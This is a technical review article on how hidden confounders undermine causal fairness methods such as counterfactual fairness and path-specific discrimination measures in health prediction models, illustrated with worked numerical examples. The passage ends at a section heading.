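# Unobserved confounders in causal fairness methods for health data

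## Causal models, confounding and fairness in health prediction

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk of a disease or an event from data about that patient. Health services routinely use such models to diagnose patients, make treatment decisions and allocate resources, as *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* describes. The models range from formulas with a few inputs to machine-learning systems with hundreds. Much of the input comes from the electronic health record (EHR), the data that health services store about a patient during care. Any such model may disadvantage an ethnic or social group. Researchers in causal fairness look for this by asking what would have happened to the same patient in a different group. To answer, they need a model of what causes what, and they usually assume that no two variables in it share an unrecorded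 cause. Such a cause is called a hidden confounder, or equivalently an unobserved or unmeasured confounder.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to identify patients who need extra care after discharge. The patient records include ethnicity, diagnoses, past visits and a rough estimate of income. They omit childhood poverty, which can reduce a person's earnings and harm their health decades later. The model gives one ethnic minority lower scores than everyone else, so fewer of its members get a nurse's visit. Ethnicity is a protected attribute, meaning that predictions and decisions should not unfairly depend on it. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* lists it alongside gender, age, religion and sexual orientation. The lower scores may be unfair, or they may reflect a lower need for care.

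In *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*, Parsons, Girwar and colleagues (2026) predicted hospital admission in the following year for 112,872 patients of general practices in the Netherlands, 16.2% of whom had a non-Western migration background. In that group 9.1% were admitted, against 9.8% of the Dutch group. The non-Western group was also nearly four years younger on average, and 28.5% of it had low socioeconomic status (SES, a person's position in income, education, occupation and wealth, or an area-level stand-in for it), against 8.0% of the Dutch group. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers estimated that the part of the effect that ran through SES was roughly 0.57 percentage points more admissions for the non-Western group, whereas the raw rates had suggested that this group needed slightly less care.

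### What group comparisons leave open

Different causes can produce the same gap between two groups, so the size of the gap does not show which cause is responsible. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates this with two models of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. In the first model, gender has no direct influence on the decision. Men are 20 points more likely to apply to a science department, and science departments' admission rate is 70 points higher, which produces the 14-point gap (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). In the second, departments make no difference and the university favours men by 14 points. A court would treat these two cases very differently. An analyst with data on departments could still tell the models apart, because admission varies by department among applicants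 of the same gender only in the first.

Hardt and colleagues (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, constructed a harder pair of scenarios, using loans as one setting. In the first, repayment differs by group, and an applicant's financial activity is related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score combines financial activity with group membership, which resembles profiling. In the second, group is correlated with wealth, wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, and the most accurate score is just wealth. They chose the probabilities so that group, repayment and score have exactly the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so no test on those three quantities can tell the scenarios apart, however many applicants it covers. Adding the underlying features hardly helps without knowledge from outside the data of what the features mean and what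 causes them. The hospital has the same problem, with "need for care" in place of "repayment".

### Structural causal models

The way out is to state the process explicitly. A structural causal model is a set of equations that states how each variable is produced from its direct causes and a noise variable, where the noise variable stands for all the unrecorded influences on that one variable. For the hospital, four equations will do:

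- Ethnicity: A = f_A(U_A)
- Socioeconomic status: S = f_S(A, U_S)
- Past clinic visits: V = f_V(A, S, U_V)
- Need for extra care: Y = f_Y(A, S, V, U_Y)

Each f is a function, which the analyst may leave unspecified, and each U is a noise variable. In the accompanying diagram, an arrow runs from each recorded variable inside an equation's brackets to the variable on its left-hand side. (Placing SES after ethnicity is a disputed choice.) The word "noise" is slightly misleading, because these variables are real things that nobody measured, such as genes or social conditions, and they may be related to each other. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, contrasts them with the residuals of a regression, which are artefacts of the analysis and are uncorrelated with the inputs by construction.

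An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. For example, do(S = 9) replaces f_S with the value 9 for every patient. The result generally differs from the data recorded for patients who happen to have S = 9, because those patients may differ from other patients in ways besides S.

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for the same individual had another variable been different. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow a coin-toss example to distinguish counterfactuals from interventions. Someone offers you $10,000 for a correct guess, you say heads, and you lose. An intervention that changes your guess from heads to tails does not change your expected winnings. But given that you said heads and lost, the counterfactual is that you would have won $10,000 had you said tails.

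In a made-up example that covers patients of one ethnic group and ignores visits, the need score is Y = 50 − 2S + U_Y, where the noise term U_Y averages zero. One patient has S = 5 and Y = 46. Without noise the equation gives 40, so this patient's noise value is 6. Setting S to 9 for everybody would produce an average need of 32, but this patient's counterfactual need would be 38, because the patient's noise value stays at 6. A question about ethnicity uses the same method on a longer causal chain. We recover the patient's noise values, change A, and then recompute S, V and Y in that order. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies this procedure to counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person's prediction be the same had their protected attribute been different.

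### Confounders, mediators and colliders

An analyst has to know a variable's place in the causal diagram before adjusting for it. A confounder is a shared cause of two other variables. Age affects both people's wealth and their chance of hospital admission, so wealth and admission would be associated even if neither affected the other. Adjusting for age removes the association it creates.

A mediator is a variable on the causal path from a cause to its effect. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) gives an example in which the severity of an illness affects the treatment a patient gets, and the treatment affects survival. Adjusting for treatment removes part of the effect of severity from the estimate. Parsons and colleagues left diagnoses out of their analysis of SES because they considered diagnoses to be mediators between migration background and hospital admission.

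A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and adjusting for it introduces bias. Suppose diabetes and broken hips are unrelated in the general population, but either can put a person in hospital. Inpatients without a broken hip must be there for some other reason, so diabetes is more common among them than among inpatients with one. This association arises only because the analysis is restricted to inpatients. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* describes adjusting for a common effect as opening a "biasing path" between its causes. A variable's role depends on the causal diagram. Carey and Wu, for example, draw treatment as a confounder, a mediator and a collider in three diagrams of the same three variables.

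### The assumption

In a structural causal model, the assumption of no hidden confounders says that the noise variables are jointly independent and that each one enters a single equation. For the hospital this means

P(U_A, U_S, U_V, U_Y) = P(U_A) P(U_S) P(U_V) P(U_Y).

An analyst can assume there are no unobserved confounders without having recorded every cause, since every causal model has noise variables for the causes it omits. Suppose a rare gene variant raises the need for care and affects nothing else in the model. It belongs to U_Y and makes predictions less precise, but it does not bias causal conclusions. Confounding arises when two equations share a noise variable or have correlated noise variables. Childhood poverty, for example, is part of both U_S, because it lowers adult income, and U_Y, because it harms adult health. Even if ethnicity influences childhood poverty, the part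 of poverty that ethnicity does not explain still affects both equations. Causal diagrams mark two variables confounded in this way with a dashed double-headed arrow between them.

Other fields word the assumption differently. Wang and colleagues set three versions side by side:

| Framework | Wording of the assumption |
|---|---|
| Structural equations | The noise variables are independent |
| Causal diagrams | No unmeasured variable is a common cause of variables in the diagram ("causal sufficiency") |
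| Potential outcomes | Given the recorded covariates L, group membership A is independent of Y(a), the outcome a person would have in group a ("ignorability") |

Ignorability concerns only the effect of A on Y, and a randomised trial would satisfy it by design. The independent-noise assumption applies to every pair of variables in the system. Childhood poverty, as a shared cause of SES and need, can therefore violate independent noise even when ignorability holds for ethnicity. This is a problem for estimating how much of the effect of ethnicity runs through SES, but not for estimating the total effect alone.

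Pearl points out that the assumptions in a diagram lie in its missing arrows. Drawing an arrow only allows for an influence of any strength, whereas omitting a double-headed arrow means assuming a correlation of exactly zero. The hospital model has four variables, which form six pairs, so it contains six such assumptions. Parsons and colleagues used 32 diagnosis groups. If each were a separate variable in a causal model that also included migration background, SES and admission, the model would have 35 variables and 595 pairs, probably too many for anyone to justify the assumption for each pair.

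### Where a shared cause can sit

Three places matter most for fairness in health data:

- Between the protected attribute and a feature. The country a patient's parents came from affects the ethnicity on the record, and it may also affect how easily the patient deals with a clinic in the local language, and so the number of visits.
- Between the protected attribute and the outcome. Ancestry affects recorded ethnicity and also the inherited risk of conditions such as sickle-cell disease.
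- Between a mediator and the outcome. Childhood poverty, with its effects on adult SES and adult health, belongs here.

Papers differ on which variables they allow to share an unobserved cause. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, allow one between the attribute and the outcome, the attribute and a mediator, or the attribute and a recorded confounder. Kilbertus and colleagues treat correlated noise between features, such as law students' earlier grades and admission test scores. Neither set-up singles out confounding between the mediator and the outcome, which the Dutch result is sensitive to. Parsons and colleagues found that the effect through SES would vanish if the noise in SES and the noise in hospital admission had a correlation of only 0.1 in absolute value. Their measure of SES left out education and occupation because 30% of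 those data were missing, and they suspect that this omission contributed to the result's fragility.

### Why the data cannot generally reveal it

Even a large database generally cannot show whether a hidden confounder is present, as the invented need score illustrates. In the data, patients one point higher on SES had need scores two points lower, a slope of −2. If the noise terms for SES and need are independent, −2 is the effect of SES. If they share a hidden cause, the slope is the effect plus Cov(U_S, U_Y)/Var(U_S), a version of an identity that Pearl gives for standardised variables. A slope of −2 could therefore combine a true effect of −0.5 with a covariance term of −1.5, or a true effect of +0.5 with a covariance term of −2.5. For the patient with S = 5 and Y = 46, the counterfactual need at S = 9 is 38 if the true effect is −2, 44 if it is −0.5, and 48 if it is +0.5, in which case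 higher SES would have increased the patient's need. If the noise is normally distributed, all three versions can generate exactly the same joint distribution of S and Y, so more records would not help to choose between them.

A causal quantity is identified if any two models that satisfy the stated assumptions and agree on the distribution of the data also agree on that quantity. Pearl shows that independent noise and a causal diagram without loops are enough to identify the effect of every intervention. Counterfactuals need more assumptions because they depend on how one person's outcomes under different conditions are related. Wang and colleagues note that even a randomised experiment cannot recover this relationship, because nobody is ever in both conditions at once. For the need score, this information came from the further assumption that the noise is simply added to the rest of the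 equation.

Data can sometimes refute a causal model as a whole. A diagram that leaves out enough arrows implies that certain variables are independent given others, and an analyst can check this against the data. In the hospital model, every variable has an arrow to every later one, so the model implies no independence among the recorded variables, and no pattern in them could contradict it.

Researchers can sometimes test for unobserved confounding if they have more kinds of data. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) proposes a statistical test that uses both a randomised trial and observational records. This may work for a drug, but no trial can assign ethnicity. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) uses observational data from several settings, such as hospitals in different regions. If the mechanisms behind treatment and outcome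 vary independently across settings, an apparent dependence between them is a sign of a hidden confounder. The test can provide evidence against unconfoundedness but cannot confirm it. It also assumes that the mechanisms vary independently, which looks doubtful for ethnicity because a minority treated badly in a region's clinics may also be treated badly in its schools and housing.

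## How counterfactual fairness depends on having no hidden confounders

No test can rule out a hidden shared cause of ethnicity and health, so anyone who builds a counterfactually fair predictor has to assume something about such causes. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced the criterion. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every patient with recorded features X = x in group a,

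P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. The term Ŷ_{A←a′} stands for the prediction this patient would have received as a member of group a′. Both sides condition on the same record, so the comparison is between two versions of one person. Comparing two real patients from different groups who happen to have the same record is something else. If ethnicity affects the number of clinic visits, two such patients with five visits each probably differ in their underlying health.

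### The three-step calculation

Kusner and colleagues compute the right-hand side with Pearl's procedure, as used earlier for the need score. They infer the patient's noise (abduction), change A (action) and recompute everything downstream, ending with the predictor's output (prediction). If the equations cannot be inverted, abduction gives a probability distribution over the noise instead of exact values.

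A hidden confounder introduces error in the first step, when the analyst infers the noise by subtracting the effect of ethnicity estimated in the fitted equations. If that estimate includes some of the confounder's effect, the inferred noise is wrong, and the error carries through the other two steps.

Deleting ethnicity from the inputs does not make a predictor fair in this sense. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive driving, which is unmeasured, causes both accidents and a preference for red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so a price based on colour alone overcharges them. In a linear model, the insurer can correct this by adding race as an input. The fitted coefficient on race then exactly cancels race's effect on colour, leaving a prediction proportional to aggressiveness.

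### Three ways to build a fair predictor

Kusner and colleagues prove that any function of variables unaffected by the protected attribute A is counterfactually fair. They describe three ways to find such variables, Levels 1 to 3, each requiring stronger assumptions than the last.

Level 1 uses only recorded non-descendants of the attribute A, meaning variables that no chain of arrows from A reaches. These variables need not be independent of A. In the Dutch admissions data age qualifies, since a different migration background would presumably not have changed anyone's date of birth. A score based on age alone therefore passes, even though its average differs between the groups. Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023), in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, defend this kind of verdict with an imaginary country, Aetastopia, where age alone determines whether a parolee reoffends and men and women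 differ in age. A parole rule based on age would favour one sex in Aetastopia. They do not count that as discrimination, because sex did not cause the age difference, but they allow that the rule might be unfair in some other way.

Few variables qualify for Level 1. Kusner and colleagues found none in their main example, a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and admission test scores, but believed that race and sex had biased all three.

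At Level 2, the modeller postulates a hidden variable that A does not affect and infers it from the record. For the law students this was "knowledge", which raises all three scores. The model draws each student's knowledge from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so it assumes that knowledge is independent of race and sex. The fitted model must therefore attribute every average difference between groups to race and sex, and none to knowledge. If one group went to worse schools for reasons that race did not cause, the model will misestimate its members' knowledge.

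At Level 3, the analyst regresses each feature on race and sex and trains the predictor on the residuals, which must be independent of race and sex. Kusner and colleagues allow the residuals of the two scores to be correlated with each other. This is harmless in their diagram because neither score affects the other. Kilbertus and colleagues draw an arrow from earlier grades to the admission test, and point out that correlated errors can then leave residuals that still depend on A, so a predictor trained on them may be unfair.

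Making predictions fairer reduced accuracy somewhat in the law school data. The root mean squared error was 0.873 with all the variables, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.918 with residuals and 0.929 with inferred knowledge. The experiment does not test the independence assumption, though, because Kusner and colleagues generated the counterfactual students from their own Level 2 model. They regard checking the causal model as a separate task, and they warn that even experiments on every variable could not confirm its equations. Elsewhere, they assume that the attribute and the outcome are unconfounded, "as expected for demographic attributes".

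In *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026) extend counterfactual fairness from single predictions to sets of plausible outcomes. Their proof requires that the noise be independent of the protected attribute A, and that the features and A together determine the noise exactly. They call the independence assumption standard in this literature.

### One residual, two verdicts

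An invented example shows how much depends on it. Let A = 1 for patients from an ethnic minority and A = 0 for the majority. A feature X, which rises with need for care, follows

X = 0.5A + 0.8U + noise,

where U (without a subscript) is a measure of deprivation that the record omits. Deprivation averages 0 in the majority and 1 in the minority. The remaining noise averages zero in both groups.

The analyst sees only A and X. The groups differ in X by 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.3 on average, so regressing X on A gives a slope of 1.3. Following Level 3, the analyst scores patients on the residual, X − 1.3A.

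A minority patient with deprivation 1.5 and noise 0.2 has X = 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.9 and a score of 0.6. To check for fairness, the analyst infers a noise value of 0.6, sets A to 0, recomputes X as 0.6 and gets the same score, so the predictor passes. Whether that result is correct depends on where the deprivation came from.

| | U is a confounder | A causes U |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded X | 1.9 | 1.9 |
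| Actual score | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Deprivation had the patient been in the majority | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| X had the patient been in the majority | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Score had the patient been in the majority | 1.4 | 0.6 |

If U is a confounder, say because the parents' country of birth shaped both the recorded ethnicity and the family's deprivation, then changing ethnicity alone leaves deprivation where it was. The patient's score is 0.8 lower than it would have been in the majority. The same gap of 0.8 applies to every minority patient. If the hospital sends a nurse to everyone who scores above 1, this patient misses a visit that their majority counterpart would get, and the hospital holds a certificate saying the score is fair. The fair score would have been X − 0.5A, but nothing in the data points to 0.5. (Had deprivation been one unit lower in the minority, the fitted slope would have been −0.3 and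 the score would have favoured minority patients by 0.8.)

If ethnicity causes the deprivation, for instance through discrimination in hiring, then the patient would have been one unit less deprived had they belonged to the majority group. The whole 1.3 is then the effect of ethnicity, so the analyst was right to subtract it and the predictor is fair.

The joint distribution of A and X is the same in both cases. Measuring deprivation would let the analyst recover 0.5 and 0.8, but the data would still not show whether ethnicity caused the difference in deprivation. More generally, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) acknowledges in its discussion of counterfactual fairness that analysts usually cannot verify that their equations describe the unfairness in the data. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) makes fairness criteria explicitly relative to the causal model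 of whoever applies them, so two people with different models can disagree about whether the same criterion holds.

*When Worlds Collide*, a companion to the original paper, proposes building predictors that are fair under several competing causal models at once. In this example, a linear score has to subtract 0.5A to be exactly fair if U is a confounder and 1.3A if ethnicity causes U, so only a score that ignores X is exactly fair under both models. An analyst who accepts approximate fairness could subtract 0.9A, which would make the score 0.4 too low for minority patients in the first case and 0.4 too high in the second. This halves the worst error, but only works if the analyst has considered both models.

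### Ancestral closure and ignorability

A set of protected attributes is ancestrally closed if it includes every cause of the attributes in it. Kusner and colleagues give the example of race and mother's race. If mother's race affects a person's race but only the person's own race is protected, a predictor may use mother's race and still be counterfactually fair. They suggest that anyone troubled by this should add mother's race to the protected set.

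Closure can change the verdict on the deprivation score from unfair to fair. Suppose the parents' country of birth is the shared cause of ethnicity and deprivation, and that it matches recorded ethnicity in every patient. Once it joins the protected set, the counterfactual changes both the parents' country of birth and the patient's ethnicity, instead of ethnicity alone. Deprivation then falls by one unit, and the score of 0.6 counts as fair, even though the patient and the record are the same.

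Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, examine what closure implies. Their definition also rules out any unobserved cause that the attribute shares with another variable. They found that almost all the models in the literature on counterfactual fairness combined closure with independent noise, and they prove that the two together imply ignorability. The argument is short:

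1. Under closure, nothing outside the protected set enters the equation for A, so A = f_A(U_A).
2. Substituting the other equations into one another leaves the features as a function of A and the remaining noise. The features a patient would have in group a are therefore X(a) = F(a, U_X), where U_X collects every noise variable except U_A.
3. For a fixed a, X(a) varies only with U_X. Independent noise makes U_X independent of U_A, and therefore of A.

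So X(a) is independent of a patient's actual group for every a. If the hospital's minority patients had belonged to the majority, their features would have had the same distribution as those of real majority patients. In the deprivation example, this holds if ethnicity causes U, because the minority patients would then have averaged 0 on X, as majority patients do. It fails if U is a confounder, because they would have averaged 0.8.

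Fawkes and colleagues doubt that ignorability often holds for a protected attribute. In the law school data, ignorability for sex would mean that the men who applied, had they been born female, would all have gone to college, taken the admission test and scored like the women who applied. If the data came from the 1950s, they argue, most of those men would probably not have reached college had they been born female. They accept treating sex at birth as close to random in a whole population, but not among people selected from it. They reject ignorability for race because a child's race is correlated with family education, neighbourhood and socioeconomic status. Adding the parents' race to the protected set does not help much, because it is correlated with the same factors a generation earlier.

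Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that closure was never a requirement, so an ancestor of A may be left out of the protected set. Silva argues that choosing what to protect is a value judgement that comes before the definition. Silva co-wrote the original paper and accepts responsibility for a confusingly worded paragraph added after discussion with reviewers. The reply corrects a misreading of the definition, but it helps less with applying Level 2 or 3 to ethnicity, which still requires the inferred noise to be independent of A.

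The two sides also disagree about a disabled law school applicant. Fawkes and colleagues imagine a disability that halves the time a person can study. Anyone who has it and still applies is probably exceptional, yet the usual model would match them with an average applicant who has no disability. Silva answers that if the disability can only lower a score, a disabled applicant would have scored at least as well without it, so a sensible fair predictor ranks them at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same score. This gets the order right but doesn't determine how much credit the disabled applicant receives. If only exceptional disabled students apply, the two groups of applicants may have nearly equal average scores, and a model that assumes ignorability would then add almost nothing to the disabled applicant's score.

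### The dispute over demographic parity

Demographic parity requires only that predictions have the same distribution in every group, so it needs no causal model. Fawkes and colleagues show that if a predictor is counterfactually fair according to a model with closure and independent noise, it also satisfies demographic parity on the data used to fit the model. Counterfactual fairness means that minority patients would get the same distribution of predictions if they were in the majority. Ignorability means that this distribution is the one real majority patients get. The two groups' predictions must therefore have the same distribution.

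The residual score averages zero in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity whether or not it is fair. If U is a confounder, the counterfactually fair score is X − 0.5A, which averages 0.8 higher in the minority and violates parity. Fawkes and colleagues prove more generally that counterfactually fair predictors can all satisfy parity only if ignorability holds in the data. They conclude that where ignorability fails, the standard method delivers demographic parity but no causal guarantee. A hospital using it could give a needier group the same distribution of scores as everyone else and describe the result as fair to each individual.

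Parity can be the wrong target even without confounding. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) prove that Kusner and colleagues' main criterion implies parity in the Berkeley case if nothing is confounded. Berkeley admitted about 44.2% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants in 1973, while rates within departments did not differ significantly by sex. The main criterion would classify that gap as unfair even if it arose entirely from which departments people applied to. An appendix to Kusner and colleagues' paper gives a version of the criterion that permits effects along chosen paths.

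Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, go further and argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity imply each other. They assume that latent variables are independent of protected attributes, noting that no causal model they know of has an arrow into the protected attribute A. From this assumption they show that counterfactual fairness implies parity, much as Fawkes and colleagues do. For the converse, they take any score that satisfies parity, treat the score itself as the latent variable, and define a new predictor that returns it. Changing A in this model does not change the latent variable, so the predictor is counterfactually fair.

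Under this construction, the residual score counts as fair even when it underrates every minority patient by 0.8. Rosenblatt and Witter say that they are free to choose their causal model, and they cite earlier work showing that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when someone else has specified the model. The second case applies to a hospital, because its patients' deprivation has an actual causal history that the analyst cannot choose.

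Their experiments also found that two simple adjustments for parity beat Kusner and colleagues' three levels on fairness, accuracy and speed. One adjustment rescales each group's predictions to a common mean and spread. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters implemented Level 1 by dropping the protected attributes and keeping every other variable. Silva objects that Kusner and colleagues set out to replace that approach.

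Silva's main reply is that neither counterfactual fairness nor demographic parity implies the other. A counterfactually fair predictor may use variables that precede the protected attribute and are associated with it, so parity can fail. Silva accepts that fairness implies parity in the special case where the predictor uses only noise that is independent of the attribute. According to Silva, Rosenblatt and Witter's step from parity to fairness fails because they treat a mathematical construct as a real cause.

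It fails even if nothing confounds the attribute. Silva's counterexample gives each person two potential values of a feature, X₀ in group 0 and X₁ in group 1, which are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The predictor standardises the feature within each group, so it satisfies parity. If both values have mean 0 and variance 1, a patient in group 0 with X = 2 gets a prediction of 2. In group 1, the same patient's prediction would average 2ρ. That average is 2 if ρ = 1 but 1 if ρ = 0.5, in which case the predictor is counterfactually unfair even though ethnicity has no average effect on the feature. No data can reveal ρ, and equations like the one for X in the deprivation example implicitly set it to 1 by giving a person the same noise in either group. Plečko and Bareinboim similarly prove that when the attribute acts through mediators, the data and the causal diagram never determine the measures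 behind counterfactual fairness, even if all the noise is independent. Ruling out hidden confounders is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the usual calculation.

Silva is right on the mathematics, and Rosenblatt and Witter's result is best read as a warning about how little the standard assumptions add to parity in practice. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still cites the equivalence between counterfactual fairness and parity as established, and counts it against counterfactual fairness. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, offer a more exact link between the two. In their model, a latent variable, such as a student's ability, is independent of group, and an analyst can recover it from the record. They also draw fresh noise for the counterfactual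 student instead of carrying over the student's own, which fixes ρ by definition. Counterfactual fairness then amounts to parity within each level of ability, which is stricter than overall parity because ability is independent of group. If a hidden shared cause made ability differ between groups, predictions could match at every level of ability and still differ overall.

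## How measures of direct and indirect discrimination depend on it

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of a protected attribute as unfair, whatever its pathway. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, consider this too strict. For example, they do not regard the effect of gender on Berkeley admissions through choice of department as unfair. Their alternative requires only that a decision stay the same when the attribute changes along the unfair pathways. To apply it, an analyst has to divide the effect of an attribute such as ethnicity into fair and unfair parts. A hidden confounder can bias the estimates of these parts even when it does not bias the estimate of the total effect.

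### Fair and unfair pathways

*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along "disallowed" pathways. It cites a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Changing race while holding the person's qualifications fixed isolates the direct effect. Researchers have made this comparison experimentally by sending out identical résumés under names that sound white or African-American.

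Indirect pathways can be unfair too. Nabi and Shpitser imagine a construction firm where gender affects both the number of children an applicant has and the applicant's score on a strength test. They would disallow the pathway through children and allow the one through strength, though for an accounting job they would disallow both. In a hospital, an effect of ethnicity on nurse visits through severity of illness looks acceptable because sicker patients need more care, but an effect through past clinic visits may not be if language barriers kept some patients away. Carey and Wu point out that the usual indirect effect combines all these pathways, so separating the fair ones from the unfair ones requires a path-specific effect, which measures the effect along chosen pathways only.

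In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) add to direct and indirect discrimination the association that comes from shared causes. In their example, a company hires only applicants with higher education, in a society where education makes people less religious. Believers therefore get fewer jobs. An expert witness who tests for effects of religion on hiring finds none, because the whole gap comes from education, which influences both. Zhang and Bareinboim call this part of the gap spurious in a technical sense, though the gap is real and may still be unfair.

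### The Standard Fairness Model

To separate the three parts, an analyst needs a causal diagram. Zhang and Bareinboim used a simple template, which Plečko and Bareinboim developed under the name Standard Fairness Model. It sorts the recorded variables into four groups:

- A, the protected attribute
- Z, the confounders, which A does not affect but which may be associated with it
- M, the mediators, which A may affect
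- Y, the outcome

The attribute A and the confounders Z affect the mediators M, and all three affect the outcome Y. A and Z may also share a hidden cause. For example, *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025), a study of deaths in intensive care, treats ethnicity as the attribute, age, sex and socioeconomic status as confounders, and chronic health, diagnosis and severity of illness as mediators.

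The template requires fewer assumptions than a full causal diagram. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the arrows inside Z or inside M don't affect the average effects, so nobody has to draw them. Hidden causes that two mediators share are also harmless. In the Dutch admissions data, a full diagram with 32 diagnosis groups requires defending assumptions about 595 pairs of variables. Grouping the diagnoses and SES together as mediators reduces the number, but still leaves 67 pairs: 33 between migration background and a mediator, 33 between a mediator and admission, and one between migration background and admission.

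### Nested counterfactuals and the three effects

Let A = 0 for the ethnic majority and A = 1 for the minority, and let M be severity of illness. The direct effect depends on a nested counterfactual, Y(1, M(0)), which is the outcome a patient would have had as a member of the minority, with severity at the level it would have had in the majority. For a majority patient, M(0) is the recorded severity, so Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome the patient would have had if their ethnicity had changed but their severity had not.

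No real patient is in this position, since belonging to the minority would usually have changed the severity too. Nabi and Shpitser interpret it by splitting the cause into components. Smoking, for example, exposes a person to smoke, which causes lung cancer, and to nicotine, which might affect health in other ways. Someone on a nicotine patch gets the nicotine of a smoker and the smoke exposure of a non-smoker. The idea is only as clear as the split, which for ethnicity might be between the name and accent that a doctor notices and the housing and working conditions that make people ill.

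With this in hand, an analyst can go from the average outcome of real majority patients to that of real minority patients in three steps:

- Direct effect: E[Y(1, M(0)) | A = 0] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]
- Indirect effect: E[Y(1) | A = 0] − E[Y(1, M(0)) | A = 0]
- Spurious effect: E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y(1) | A = 0]

The direct effect changes the ethnicity of majority patients and holds their severity fixed. The indirect effect then lets their severity respond. The spurious effect replaces them with actual minority patients, who may differ in age or other confounders. The sum is the recorded gap, E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]. (Zhang and Bareinboim define the indirect and spurious terms in the opposite direction, so their version of the sum has minus signs.)

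Under the Standard Fairness Model, each effect equals an expression without counterfactuals:

- Direct: Σ (E[Y | A = 1, z, m] − E[Y | A = 0, z, m]) P(m | A = 0, z) P(z | A = 0)
- Indirect: Σ E[Y | A = 1, z, m] (P(m | A = 1, z) − P(m | A = 0, z)) P(z | A = 0)
- Spurious: Σ E[Y | A = 1, z, m] P(m | A = 1, z) (P(z | A = 1) − P(z | A = 0))

The sums run over all values z and m. Every term is an average or a proportion that ordinary regression can estimate from records. Zhang and Bareinboim show that in a linear model without interactions, the direct effect is the coefficient on A in a regression of Y on A, M and Z. The indirect effect is the coefficient on M in that regression multiplied by the coefficient on A in a regression of M on A and Z.

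An average direct effect of zero does not rule out direct discrimination, even when all the assumptions hold. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that favours men by 20 percentage points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. These effects cancel out across the whole population, but among actual female applicants, who are more often young, being male would have raised the chance of getting a job by 3.6 points.

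### What each hidden confounder breaks

The formulas are valid only under certain independence conditions, which apply among patients with the same Z:

- For the direct effect, Y(a, m), the outcome a patient would have in group a with severity m, must be independent of A. Within each actual group, it must also be independent of M(a′), the severity the patient would have in group a′.
- For the indirect effect, M(a) must be independent of A as well.
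- For the spurious effect, Y(a) must be independent of A. This is ignorability, and it also identifies the total effect.

Nabi and Shpitser require M(a) to be independent of A for the direct effect too. Their version of this effect averages over both groups, so calculating it also requires the severity that minority patients would have had if they had belonged to the majority group.

Independent noise guarantees all of these conditions because, once Z is fixed, M(a′) varies only with the noise in severity and Y(a, m) only with the noise in the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim list five kinds of hidden shared cause that the model rules out, each of which would break a condition.

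| Hidden shared cause of | Condition it breaks, given Z | Effects it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute and outcome | Y(a, m) independent of A | Direct, indirect, spurious |
| Attribute and mediator | M(a) independent of A | Indirect, spurious |
| Mediator and outcome | Y(a, m) independent of M(a′) | Direct, indirect |
| Confounder and outcome | Y(a, m) independent of A | Direct, indirect, spurious |
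| Confounder and mediator | M(a) independent of A | Indirect, spurious |

The estimated parts always add up to the recorded gap, so a hidden confounder can only move some of the gap from one part to another. This error is hard to notice because the total looks right.

In the rows for confounders, socioeconomic status (SES) can be a collider. If SES shares one hidden cause with ethnicity and another with health, adjusting for it creates an association between those two causes. But the analyst can't skip the adjustment, because SES also affects health. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that a hidden common cause of the confounders (Z) and the outcome (Y) leaves none of the effects identified, unless splitting Z into its separate variables reveals a set that is safe to adjust for.

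Childhood poverty, which harms both adult SES and adult health, can therefore distort different effects depending on where the causal diagram places SES. If SES is a mediator, as in the Dutch study, childhood poverty distorts the direct and indirect effects but not the spurious one. If SES is a confounder, as in Plečko and colleagues' diagram, it can distort all three.

### Why randomising the attribute would not help

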